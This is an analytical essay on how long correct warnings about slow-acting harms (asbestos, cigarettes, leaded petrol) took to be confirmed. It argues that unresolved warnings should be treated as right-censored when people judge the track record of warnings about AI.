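# Time lags and unresolved cases in scoring warnings about slow-acting technological harms

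## Why the date of scoring changes the verdict on a warning

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust in workroom air had injured the people who breathed it. She was right, but nobody scoring her warning twenty years later could have marked it true, because a Factory Inspectorate inquiry in 1917 had found no further evidence against asbestos (Bartrip, *Too little, too late?*, 1998). The official finding that the dust scars the lungs came in 1930.

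Many past warnings about technology proved correct, and many others came to nothing. One way to decide how much weight to give a new warning is to count how the old ones turned out. The result depends on the date of the count, because when a harm builds slowly, a correct warning can go unconfirmed for decades, and during that time it looks much like a mistaken one.

### Warnings and base rates

For scoring, a warning is a public, dated claim that a named technology causes or will cause a named harm. Deane's warning qualifies because it appeared in a published annual report and named both the material and the injury. General unease about factories would not qualify. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, but doctors warned about those much later. Those warnings are scored separately, each from its own date.

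The base rate is the share of a defined set of warnings that turn out true. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of his book of the same name. That makes a base rate of 58 per cent. The rate depends heavily on how the set was chosen. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* can't provide a base rate, because it collects fourteen histories of hazards that governments and others once took to be harmless, and so nearly every warning in it came true.

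People compile base rates to get a starting estimate for a case they do not yet understand, but in arguments about AI the record of past warnings is mostly used as a reason for doubt. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a paper for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, traced a "Tech Panic Cycle" through printed books, recorded sound and film, and concluded that policymakers should put rules aimed at generative AI on hold. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) infers a common social pattern from the large number of technological apocalypses that people have expected, but grants that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for a proper dataset of these cases, with a column for whether the people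 working on the technology believed it was dangerous. Its author hoped it would answer sceptics who hold that panic about new technology is "basically always wrong", and thought it worth up to $20,000.

Grady and Castro's evidence is too weak for their conclusion. Their worked cases come from the creative industries, where critics feared for morals and musicians' jobs, and none involves a slow-acting poison. Their cycle also ends when the public embraces the tool and the press moves on, so it tracks attention, which is a poor guide to whether a warning was right. Asbestos dropped out of the British inspectors' annual reports after 1911 and did not reappear until 1928, two years before the harm was proven. Anyone judging by attention during those seventeen years would have dismissed Deane's warning as a forgotten scare.

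### Vindicated, refuted, open

At any date of scoring, a warning is vindicated, refuted or open. It is vindicated if an official or scientific consensus body has found the harm to be real; the first such finding is the accepted proof. It is refuted if such bodies accept that the harm is absent. Otherwise it is open. This definition deliberately requires a consensus body, which can delay vindication. By 1918, twelve years before the official finding, insurance companies in the United States and Canada, which had money at stake, were declining to cover asbestos workers. But insurers can be wrong, and a scorer who accepts any confident party as the judge will find one for almost every scare.

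"Refuted" needs its own test, because it is easy to find no evidence of a harm. Hansen and Tickner offer a workable one in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They reviewed 88 cases in which critics had alleged needless regulation, and accepted that a risk was not real only where the evidence of no harm reached "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent on the scale they borrowed from the UN's climate panel. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and another third were still unresolved. Only four met their full definition of a false alarm, but that understates the number of refuted warnings, because the definition also required that a government had acted. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism was excluded for that reason alone, although large studies and every review they cite had gone against it.

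Hansen and Tickner rightly count the warning about mobile phones and brain tumours as undecided, since the tumours may take more than ten years to appear. Most scientific reviews at the time found that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use, and several bodies added that there was not enough information about longer use. A critic could report only the first finding and treat it as evidence that phones were safe.

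A warning's state therefore applies only as of a given date. Mazur deliberately chose cases a generation old, from a book published in 1977, because the judgement on many of them had changed by the time he wrote. His publisher says he had 30 to 50 years of hindsight. That is a long time for this kind of work, yet Deane's warning would still have been scored as open after thirty years.

### Four dates

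Dating a warning requires four dates: when exposure to the technology began, when somebody issued the warning, when a consensus body accepted the proof, and when a government acted. For asbestos in Britain, these dates are fairly clear. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the start of mining at Thetford, Canada, to 1879. Deane gave her warning in 1898. The Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* provided the proof in 1930, and dust regulations followed in 1931. The delay can be measured between any two of these dates, which gives six possible answers to how long it took.

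| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure begins (1879) | Warning issued (1898) | 19 |
| Exposure begins (1879) | Proof accepted (1930) | 51 |
| Exposure begins (1879) | Action taken (1931) | 52 |
| Warning issued (1898) | Proof accepted (1930) | 32 |
| Warning issued (1898) | Action taken (1931) | 33 |
| Proof accepted (1930) | Action taken (1931) | 1 |

Writers on asbestos choose among these intervals, and sometimes stretch them, without always saying so. The European Environment Agency compares Deane's report with the British decision in 1998 to ban white asbestos, a gap of a hundred years. The Independent counts more than eighty years from 1899, when a London doctor saw an early case, to "proper" regulation. Both choices are defensible, but neither measures the lag, which is the time from the first documented warning to accepted proof. The lag for Deane's warning is 32 years.

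Bartrip would object to counting from 1898. Asbestos took up less than six lines of the following year's 536-page report, and he argues that there was no compelling medical evidence against it until the late 1920s. In his view, it is hindsight to combine the early mentions into a warning that officials ignored. Counting from William Cooke's 1924 article in the *British Medical Journal*, on the death of an asbestos spinner named Nellie Kershaw, would shorten the lag to six years. Deane's report does meet the definition of a warning, so 1898 remains the start date. But Bartrip's objection points to a bias in how such dates are found. Historians search old inspectors' reports for asbestos because they know it proved harmful, and hardly anyone searches them for brief mentions of a dust that proved harmless. As a result, true warnings get very early start dates, while equally obscure false ones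 are left out of the record.

### Right-censoring

Medical statisticians have long dealt with outcomes that are not yet known. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) uses a study of women in Edinburgh diagnosed with ovarian cancer between January 1990 and December 1999. The researchers followed them until the end of December 2000. Suppose two women were alive on that date, one diagnosed in the first month of the study and the other in the last. The first had survived nearly eleven years and the second about one, but the researchers don't know either woman's full survival time. Recording them as cured would be absurd, and excluding them would waste the information that they had survived that long. Both observations are right-censored, meaning the outcome had not occurred by the last date of observation and, if it occurs, will fall later, to the right on a time-line.

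This kind of censoring is common. In the data behind *A flowgraph model for bladder carcinoma*, 499 of 957 patients had had no recurrence or progression by their last check-up. The analysts kept these patients in the analysis and recorded how long each had gone without either event.

An open warning is like those patients. Its follow-up time runs from the day it is issued to the day it is scored, and the event is a verdict. Deane's warning in 1918 had twenty years of follow-up and no verdict, so the correct entry was "lag greater than twenty years". Some scorers allow far less time. Grady and Castro cite a *Wired* article of 2000, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", as an alarm that had deflated within eight years, and their evidence is a milder sequel in the same magazine. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, published in December 2025, reassesses that year's claims about existential risk, partly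 on the grounds that no self-accelerating redesign of AI systems had yet appeared. Critics can challenge the reasoning behind a warning on the day it appears, but how much the absence of harm counts against it depends on whether the harm should have happened by then.

Two functions keep track of this. The survival function S(t) is the share of cases with no outcome by time t, where t runs from each case's own starting point and not from a calendar date. Its complement,

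F(t) = 1 − S(t),

is the share that have had their outcome by then. In the Edinburgh study S(5 years) was 0.29, so F(5 years) was 0.71. Clark and colleagues also describe a lung-cancer trial that shows how far the moment of counting can move a figure. Among patients who received radiotherapy alone, S(t) fell to one half at 232 days. By the final analysis 70 of the 86, or 81 per cent, had relapsed. Someone who read the curve at 232 days and someone who tallied the relapses at the end would report very different risks for the same people.

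Warnings add a complication because the harm can be either confirmed or ruled out. Suppose ten people each issue a warning in the same year. After ten years, official bodies have confirmed one of the harms and ruled out another, so S(10) = 0.8 and F(10) = 0.2. After forty years, they have confirmed five and ruled out three, so S(40) = 0.2 and F(40) = 0.8. An early scorer finds one true warning in ten, and a late scorer finds five in ten. Both figures also depend on whether the scorer drops the open warnings, counts them as false or counts them as true. F(t) is the share of warnings that have received any verdict, not the base rate, so even a high value doesn't show how many warnings were true. S(t) may never reach zero, because some warnings may never get a verdict.

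The ten imaginary warnings were all issued at the same time, which makes the calculation easy. Real warnings are issued in different decades, so at any date of scoring some have had a century to resolve and others only a few months, and a simple proportion ignores this difference.

### Latency, lag and the delay before regulation

Discussions of how long technological harms take often confuse three intervals. The first, disease latency, is the biological delay between a person's first exposure and detectable illness. For asbestos, Gee and Greenberg give ten years or more of exposure for most cases of lung scarring, 20 to 25 years from first exposure for lung cancer and about forty on average for mesothelioma. The second is the lag between a warning and its confirmation, and latency accounts for only part of it. By 1898 people had been mining asbestos for nineteen years, long enough for some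 of them to fall ill. Much of the wait after that had other causes, including the industry's small size and the ease with which doctors mistook the disease for tuberculosis. The third interval, the delay before regulation, depends on governments and can be short even when the other two are long.

For cholera in Victorian London, the latency of the harm, the time to proof and the time to action were very different. The latency was a matter of hours. John Snow, a London physician, published his case for contaminated water as the cause in 1849, and on 7 September 1854 he recommended that the authorities take the handle off the Broad Street pump, which they did the next day. Yet that same year the General Board of Health saw "no reason to adopt this belief", and the biological mechanism was not established until Robert Koch announced the cholera bacterium in 1884, thirty years after the handle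 was removed.

Governments also act on warnings that turn out false. In 1977 the United States required a label on the sweetener saccharin because officials believed it caused cancer in people, and Hansen and Tickner count that as one of their four genuine false alarms. A scorer who treats regulation as confirmation of a warning would have marked saccharin true in 1977 and the water theory of cholera true thirty years before Koch. Accepted proof is the better end point for a base rate, even though it comes late.

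Two questions remain. The first is how to count unresolved warnings in a base rate, since leaving them out and guessing their outcomes both distort it. The second is what the answer means for warnings about AI, most of which are recent and some of which concern systems that nobody has built yet.

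## Asbestos and tobacco: how long proof took when disease was slow

The 32-year lag for Lucy Deane's report applies only to the warning that asbestos dust scars the lungs. Later warnings about lung cancer and mesothelioma gained acceptance much faster. Most people who cite tobacco mean a single harm, lung cancer from cigarettes, but the lag can be seven years or several centuries, depending on who gets credit for the first warning.

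### Scarred lungs, 1898 to 1930

In 1906 a British government committee was deciding which industrial diseases should qualify for compensation. Montague Murray, a doctor at Charing Cross Hospital in London, told it about a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for about fourteen years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb out the fibres. The man said he was the only one still alive of the ten people working in that room when he arrived. Gee and Greenberg point out that nobody checked this. Murray also told the committee that factories now took considerable trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely than before. The committee left asbestos off its list.

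The same year, the French inspector Auribault published stronger evidence in *Note sur l'hygiène et la sécurité des ouvriers* (1906). He described an asbestos mill that opened near Condé-sur-Noireau in Normandy in 1890 and ran for five years without artificial ventilation. About fifty of its workers died in that time, including 16 of the 17 people the director had brought from a cotton mill he used to own. Gee and Greenberg describe the fifty as women, but Auribault's text includes both men and women. Auribault got his numbers from the director, and a former foreman who had been at the mill since it opened confirmed them, though neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

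Auribault's explanation of the deaths was less reliable. He blamed silica crystals and thought that tuberculosis and the first recruits' poor health had contributed. He may have been right about tuberculosis. The Factory Department later found that even heavy exposure usually took about 13 years to kill, so five years looks too short for asbestos scarring alone. A sceptic in 1906 could reasonably have accepted every death at Condé and still doubted that asbestos was the main cause.

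By early 1928 the British inspectors knew of only two deaths that experts had blamed on asbestos, those of Murray's patient and Nellie Kershaw. Then a Glasgow hospital admitted an asbestos worker with badly scarred lungs and no sign of tuberculosis or exposure to other harmful dusts. Edward Merewether, a newly appointed medical inspector, went on to examine workers across the industry. Of the 363 he counted, 95 had definite scarring. He found none among those who had worked for less than five years, but 17 of the 21 who had worked for twenty years or more (81 per cent) had it. Gee and Greenberg give the figure for this last group as 66 per cent.

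Merewether warned readers against taking 26 per cent (95 of 363) as the rate for the industry. He had picked long-serving workers because there were so few of them. After correcting for this, he put the rate at rather less than one in eight, since most workers had not been there long enough to develop the disease. His figures also missed many of the sickest people, because all but one of those he examined were at work that day. Neither problem weakened his main finding, because the rate of disease rose so steeply with years of exposure.

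### Two cancers with much shorter lags

In the mid-1930s, doctors began reporting lung cancer in people with asbestosis, the lung scarring caused by asbestos. These reports described autopsies of only a few people, so the link could have been coincidence. The clear causal claim came in 1938, when three German papers reported evidence of a link, according to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Two of the researchers, Nordmann and Sorge, called lung cancer the occupational cancer of asbestos workers and thought that about 12 per cent of people with asbestosis might develop it. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer with asbestosis a compensable disease. The lag was five years from the 1938 papers, or eight from the autopsy reports of 1935.

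Britain took far longer to accept the link between asbestos and lung cancer. In 1953 Turner Brothers, the country's best-known asbestos manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers in Rochdale. Doll followed 113 men who had worked in dusty areas for at least twenty years and compared their death rates with those of the whole male population. Thirty-nine had died, against 15.4 expected. Eleven of the deaths were from lung cancer, against 0.8 expected. Doll published in 1955, but the government took about another thirty years to compensate workers for lung cancer, and only if they also had asbestosis.

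The same warning therefore has a lag of five years by the German date and about 47 by the British one. Accepted proof here means the first official finding, so the lag is five years. That result is somewhat doubtful, because one wartime government's compensation rule is weak evidence of a scientific consensus, and Doll had to rediscover the link twelve years later. A scorer who used only English-language records would also miss the 1943 date.

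The warning about mesothelioma began with a South African doctor named Sleggs, who noticed in 1955 that this very rare tumour kept appearing near the asbestos mines. He and a pathologist, J. C. Wagner, toured the area and asked families and workmates where the victims had worked and lived. They found past contact with asbestos in all but two of 47 cases. Some had played on the waste dumps as children. Wagner and his colleagues published their findings in 1960.

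By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause, largely because of two researchers independent of the industry. In New York, Irving Selikoff could not get company records, so he used a trade union's. Among 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure, he found 339 with asbestosis, a lung-cancer rate seven times normal and several mesotheliomas. In London, Muriel Newhouse searched hospital pathology records back to 1917 and found 76 mesotheliomas. More than half the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the rest had lived within half a mile of one factory. The lag is four years, although its end date is based on general expert agreement, not a single body's formal finding.

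Mesothelioma is the slowest of the three diseases, but its warning had the shortest lag, partly because the tumour is so rare. Lung cancer has many causes, so Doll needed to know how many cases to expect among men of the same age. Mesothelioma hardly ever occurs without asbestos, so 45 exposed patients out of 47 were persuasive without a comparison group. Doctors in 1960 also already knew that asbestos was dangerous, and they would probably have been slower to suspect a new material.

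The slowness of the disease mostly delayed the warnings. Deane's warning came 19 years after commercial mining began, but the warning about lung cancer took 59 years and the one about mesothelioma 81. A tally of lags that starts from each warning leaves those years out.

### Why deaths peak after use has fallen

Mesothelioma takes about forty years to appear on average, but the exposure that causes it can be brief. A British surgeon who trained and worked at a London hospital between 1966 and 1973 breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels beneath it. He died of mesothelioma at 47. His family won compensation in May 2000, so he died at most 34 years after his first exposure.

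The number of deaths in any year therefore depends on exposures spread over many earlier years:

D(t) = Σ N(s) × r(t − s).

Here D(t) is the number of deaths from the disease in year t, N(s) is the number of people first exposed in an earlier year s, and r(t − s) is the share of them who die of the disease t − s years later. Suppose, for simplicity, that one exposed person in a hundred dies of mesothelioma, always exactly forty years after first exposure. If 10,000 people in a country are first exposed in 1950, 30,000 in 1970 and 5,000 in 1990, then 100 people from these groups will die in 1990, 300 in 2010 and 50 in 2030. New exposures in 1990 are five-sixths lower than in 1970, but yearly deaths will triple between 1990 and 2010.

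Gee and Greenberg show British mesothelioma deaths peaking 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did, a gap longer than the disease's average latency. One likely reason is that the risk keeps rising for as long as an exposed person lives. Another is that the asbestos stayed in buildings, where it went on exposing people long after it was imported.

Later generations have fared much better. *Past and current asbestos exposure and future mesothelioma risks in Britain* reports that the death rate from mesothelioma up to the age of 50 was 184 per million for men born in 1940–44 and 35 per million for men born in 1960–64. The average number of asbestos fibres in lung samples fell by a similar proportion. Total deaths could still rise as these rates fell, because the heavily exposed older men were only then reaching the ages at which mesothelioma is most common.

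Latency varies with the dose. Merewether found that heavy asbestos dust could produce full lung scarring in seven to nine years, while lighter dust might take 15, 20 or 25. Cleaning up a factory therefore protected the workers but made any remaining harm slower to appear.

### Bans that came long after the proof

Britain adopted a ban on all forms of asbestos in 1998, and it took effect in 1999. The European Union agreed its own ban in 1999 and gave members until 2005 to comply. The United States tried to phase out most asbestos products in 1989 but lost in court. Its next broad attempt came in March 2024, when the Environmental Protection Agency issued *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). The rule prohibits several uses of white asbestos, the last type still used in the country.

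In June 2025 the EPA told a federal appeals court that it would spend about thirty months reconsidering its asbestos rule (The Independent, *EPA will revisit Biden-era ban on the last type of asbestos*, 2025). It dropped that plan within weeks (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). Its lawyers defended the rule at a hearing in June 2026, where the judges asked almost entirely about whether the challengers had the right to sue (Borst, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*, 2026). The court later ruled that none of them had shown that they did. The rule stays in place, but the judges never decided whether the agency had exceeded its powers (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*).

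Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S* counts 126 years from Deane's warning to the American ban. The subtraction is correct, but the two dates belong to different warnings. Deane wrote about lung injury and did not mention cancer, while the harms listed in the American rule include mesothelioma and cancers of the lung and ovary. Most of the 126 years also came after official bodies had accepted the harm, and they reflect court procedure and changing politics more than scientific doubt.

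### Cigarettes and lung cancer

Machine-made cigarettes spread from the 1880s, and lung cancer, once rare, became common in the first half of the twentieth century. Many other things changed in those decades, including motor traffic, road tar and the accuracy of diagnosis. To test tobacco against these other possible explanations, researchers used case-control studies, in which they asked people with the disease and similar people without it about their past habits and compared the answers.

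Franz Hermann Müller, a doctor in Cologne, published an early study of smoking and lung cancer in 1939. He compared 86 men with lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar age. Three of the men with cancer were non-smokers, against 14 of the healthy men. In 1943 Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger in Jena compared 93 men with lung cancer with 270 without it, and found that about 3 per cent of the men with cancer and 16 per cent of the others were non-smokers. Both studies had real weaknesses. Müller relied on relatives to describe the habits of the dead, and in Jena well over half the healthy men approached did not return a usable form. The studies also appeared in German just before and during the Second World War, and few researchers elsewhere took notice.

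Two much larger studies came out in 1950. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham classed 96.5 per cent of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer as moderately heavy to chain smokers, compared with 73.7 per cent of male hospital patients without lung cancer. In London, Doll and Austin Bradford Hill matched 709 lung-cancer patients with 709 other patients of the same sex and similar age, nearly all from the same hospitals. Among the men, 2 of the 649 cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 other patients.

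In Doll and Hill's data, the odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the men with cancer and 622 to 27 among the rest. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, this is close to the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers', but the estimate is rough because the cancer group included only two non-smokers.

A case-control study depends on memory, and interviewers who know the diagnosis may press harder for a history of smoking. Doll and Hill checked for such bias by looking at patients whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These patients' smoking histories resembled those of the comparison group. Still, hospital patients may differ from other people in ways that matching cannot remove.

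Doll and Hill got round this by recording smoking first and waiting for the deaths. In October 1951 they wrote to every doctor on the British medical register, and about 40,000 sent usable replies. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* lists reports from this study in 1954, 1956 and 1964. The first was based on only 36 deaths from lung cancer. By 1956 there had been 84, and the yearly death rate from the disease was 1.66 per thousand among the heaviest smokers, about 24 times the rate of 0.07 among non-smokers.

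In June 1957 Britain's Medical Research Council stated that the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence on smoking and lung cancer was "direct cause and effect". The Royal College of Physicians reached the same conclusion in its report of March 1962. In January 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General found that cigarette smoking was causally related to lung cancer in men. It said the evidence for women pointed the same way but was less extensive.

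### Fisher's objections

From July 1957, R. A. Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics, wrote letters and articles attacking the conclusion that smoking caused lung cancer. He agreed that smokers got more lung cancer, but argued that this did not show causation because nobody had assigned people to smoke at random. He suggested that the early stages of the disease might irritate the lungs and lead people to smoke for relief, or that some genes might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to cancer.

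Fisher had some evidence for the second idea. In a set of German male twins, 33 of 51 identical pairs had the same smoking habits, compared with 11 of 31 fraternal pairs. He also cited Doll and Hill's 1950 finding that their cancer patients reported inhaling slightly less often than the comparison group, the reverse of what one would expect if smoke caused the cancer. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but they were serious and needed answers.

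The idea that the disease came before the smoking was the weakest. Most smokers start young, decades before lung cancer appears, and the British doctors had reported their smoking before they fell ill. The inhaling result was harder to explain. People may be poor judges of how deeply they inhale, and later studies found a higher risk among inhalers, so the 1950 figure now seems to rest on unreliable answers to a vague question.

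Jerome Cornfield, an American statistician, and five colleagues gave the best reply to the genetic argument in 1959. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers. Smokers will then appear to have a risk R times that of non-smokers, where

R = [1 + p₁(g − 1)] / [1 + p₀(g − 1)].

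A gene could fully account for smokers' higher risk of lung cancer only if its frequency differed between smokers and non-smokers by a larger factor than the risk did, however dangerous the gene was. To make smokers look nine times as likely to get lung cancer, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among them. If 10 per cent of non-smokers carried it, more than 90 per cent of smokers would have to carry it. The heaviest-smoking doctors had 24 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a gene to explain that difference, at most about 4 per cent of non-smokers could carry it, even if every one of those heavy smokers did.

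Nobody had found a gene remotely like this. The twin data suggested that heredity affects smoking, a much weaker claim. Genes also cannot explain the rise in lung cancer within two generations, because a population's genes change far too slowly. Fisher was right that a correlation alone could not settle the matter, but by 1959 his alternative was very improbable.

The same reasoning applies to asbestos. Many of Doll's Rochdale workers presumably smoked, so a critic could have blamed cigarettes for their cancers. In a later American study, smoking alone raised the risk to ten times normal, asbestos alone to five times, and the two together to more than fifty times. Even if every Rochdale worker had smoked and nobody else in Britain had, smoking would have produced about a tenfold excess, and Doll found nearly fourteenfold. Eleven deaths are too few to rely on that difference alone, but smoking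 was widespread among British men in general, so it could explain only a small part of the excess.

### Where to start the clock on tobacco

The first tobacco warning has no agreed date. The lag is shortest when counted from the two large studies of 1950, and eleven years longer when counted from Müller. People who want to show that the danger was always obvious sometimes start from King James I of England, whose *Counterblaste to Tobacco* of 1604 called smoking "dangerous to the lungs". The lag also depends, though much less, on which official finding is chosen as its end point.

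| First warning | Lag to Medical Research Council, 1957 | Lag to Royal College of Physicians, 1962 | Lag to US Surgeon General, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doll and Hill; Wynder and Graham, 1950 | 7 years | 12 years | 14 years |
| Müller, 1939 | 18 years | 23 years | 25 years |
| James I, 1604 | 353 years | 358 years | 360 years |

James I does not qualify, because he named no particular disease and the people he was criticising smoked pipes. If any later lung disease can vindicate a phrase that broad, it is hard to see how it could ever have turned out false. Starting in 1950 is too late, because it skips an earlier public claim that named both the product and the disease. It does not matter that few people outside Germany had read that claim, since Deane's report had few attentive readers either.

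That leaves 1939 as the start date. The end date is 1957, when the Medical Research Council became the first of the three bodies to accept the harm. The resulting lag of 18 years is best treated as a minimum, because individual doctors had voiced the suspicion before Müller. An end date of 1962 or 1964 is also defensible, since those reports came after Fisher's criticisms and could take them into account. But waiting until the last prominent critic has been answered would make the end date depend on how stubborn the critics are.

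### What held the proof back

Slow disease made it hard to show whether any given level of exposure was safe. In 1955 few Rochdale workers had spent their whole careers under the dust controls of the 1930s, so nobody could say whether the controls prevented cancer. By the time enough years had passed, factories had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". At a New York conference in 1964, researchers reporting on Rochdale suggested that the special hazards of the work might have disappeared completely. Selikoff's results suggested otherwise, but the excess of lung cancer he found had become statistically clear only after 25 years of follow-up.

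Missing records did at least as much harm in the early decades. Deane wrote in 1898 that reliable comparative death statistics were the only convincing proof in less obvious cases, and that inspectors had neither the time nor opportunity to collect them. Auribault tried to check the deaths at Condé in the civil registers, but these listed the dead only as spinners or weavers, without recording whether they had worked with cotton or asbestos. Because sick workers left the industry, a visitor to a factory saw the healthy ones who had stayed. As late as 1952, the Turner Brothers doctor took comfort from Canadian miners who were still vigorous in their seventies.

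The British asbestos workforce was also small. Bartrip notes that the 1921 census found only 3,762 people in the industry, and medical research on dust focused on silica, which affected far more workers. By contrast, half the country smoked, but death certificates did not record smoking, so Müller and his successors had to build their own comparison groups.

Industry also worked to prolong doubt, and the documents showing this are unusually clear for tobacco. On 4 January 1954, American cigarette companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* in more than 400 newspapers. It denied that there was proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer and promised money for research. In a 1969 internal paper, the manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the major companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public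 about the dangers of smoking.

There is less evidence for asbestos, but it supports the same conclusion. Turner Brothers' directors tried and failed to suppress Doll's findings. The industry had two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice. An industry representative called Selikoff a "disturbing sore thumb". According to Scientific American, which cites no documents, companies later tried to discredit him and cast doubt on the science, much as the tobacco industry had.

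Organised doubt can explain very little of the lags, because most of it came too late. The *Frank Statement* appeared three years before the Medical Research Council's finding and ten before the Surgeon General's, and the 1969 paper came after both. In Britain the first asbestos warning went unconfirmed for 32 years with no known campaign of this sort against it. Organised doubt may have made official bodies more cautious in the 1950s, but that effect is impossible to measure. Its larger effect probably came after the proof, when companies were trying to hold off regulation, win lawsuits and keep their customers.

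| Warning | Exposure begins | First warning | Accepted proof | Years before the warning | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos scars the lungs | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 | 19 | 32 years |
| Asbestos causes lung cancer | 1879 | 1938 | 1943 (Germany) | 59 | 5 years |
| The same, by British compensation | 1879 | 1938 | about 1985 | 59 | about 47 years |
| Asbestos causes mesothelioma | 1879 | 1960 | 1964 (expert agreement) | 81 | 4 years |
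| Cigarettes cause lung cancer | 1880s | 1939 | 1957 | about 55 | at least 18 years |
| The same, counting from 1950 | 1880s | 1950 | 1957 | about 65 | 7 years |

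## Leaded petrol and ozone depletion: an early dismissal and a fast confirmation

American experts began arguing publicly about leaded petrol only two years after it went on sale. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked the government to keep studying the question. The government left that work to the industry, and it was 1973 before a federal agency found that lead from exhaust endangered the public. The warning that CFCs, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer won acceptance in fourteen years, even though official forecasts of the damage shrank for part of that time.

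### Warnings about lead in petrol, 1922 to 1925

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that wastes power and limits how hard an engine can work. The new fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923 under the brand name Ethyl. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous and built up in the body.

The chemist William Mansfield Clark warned about leaded petrol before it first went on sale. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) quotes a letter of October 1922 in which he told the US Public Health Service that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". He thought lead dust would probably hang close to the ground on busy streets. One of the service's directors opposed an investigation, partly because it might take a year. The Surgeon General wrote to the chemical company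 DuPont instead. Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust from leaded petrol. By the second half of 1924, the contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, approve the results before publication. In late October, five of the 49 people in the tetraethyl lead plant at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died and 35 others fell severely ill. Some of them hallucinated. The day after the last death, the Bureau announced that its tests had found little danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned the fuel anyway.

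In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, estimated that between 11 and 15 men had died across all the plants. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* gives at least 17. These men had handled the concentrated additive, while drivers used petrol that contained less than one part in a thousand of it. The companies were right that the deaths were poor evidence about exhaust, but the deaths did show how little anyone had checked before production began.

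On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a conference* (1925) includes Henderson's speech there. He noted that the dust in a government test chamber was 10 per cent lead after some months of exhaust, and that garages would be exposed for far longer. He also argued that many people already carried lead from other sources, and that a small extra dose might sicken a house painter whose body could only just get rid of lead as fast as he took it in. Henderson expected the harm to spread so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

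Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, doubted that any rules could make leaded petrol safe. According to Rosner and Markowitz, she told the conference that managers might be able to control lead inside a plant, but that nobody could control it across a whole country.

Most of the public health experts wanted proof of harm before a ban. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that the statistics of large cities gave no reason to stop sales. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months on the market should have been long enough for some poisonings to come to light. Few people there knew that Hayhurst was also a consultant for the Ethyl Corporation. His argument would have worked for a poison that acted in days, but 27 months without obvious cases was weak evidence that low doses of lead were safe.

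Clark's letter was private, so it does not count as a warning, which is defined as a public claim. The 1925 conference is a safe start date for the lag. Labour activists had publicly opposed the fuel some months earlier, but counting from then would lengthen the lag by a year at most.

### What the committee studied

The Ethyl Corporation had suspended sales on 5 May, and the conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint a committee of independent scientists. He chose seven and wanted an answer by January if possible. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio.

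| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded petrol | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded petrol | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The drivers in the first group had used leaded petrol for about two years. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting the fuel, provided the states regulated how companies distributed and used it. Sales resumed that year.

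This was a sensible design for a study that had to finish in months. It had comparison groups, and the factory workers showed what heavy exposure looked like. But it was far too small to establish that the fuel was safe. Suppose that a share p of exposed men develop recognisable lead poisoning within two years. The chance of finding no cases among the 134 exposed drivers and garage workers is

(1 − p)¹³⁴.

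When p is 2.2 per cent, that chance is still 5 per cent. So by the usual statistical standard, even finding no cases could not have ruled out poisoning in one exposed man in 45. The study also could not have detected illness that took ten years to appear, or shown how lead affected children, because it included no children.

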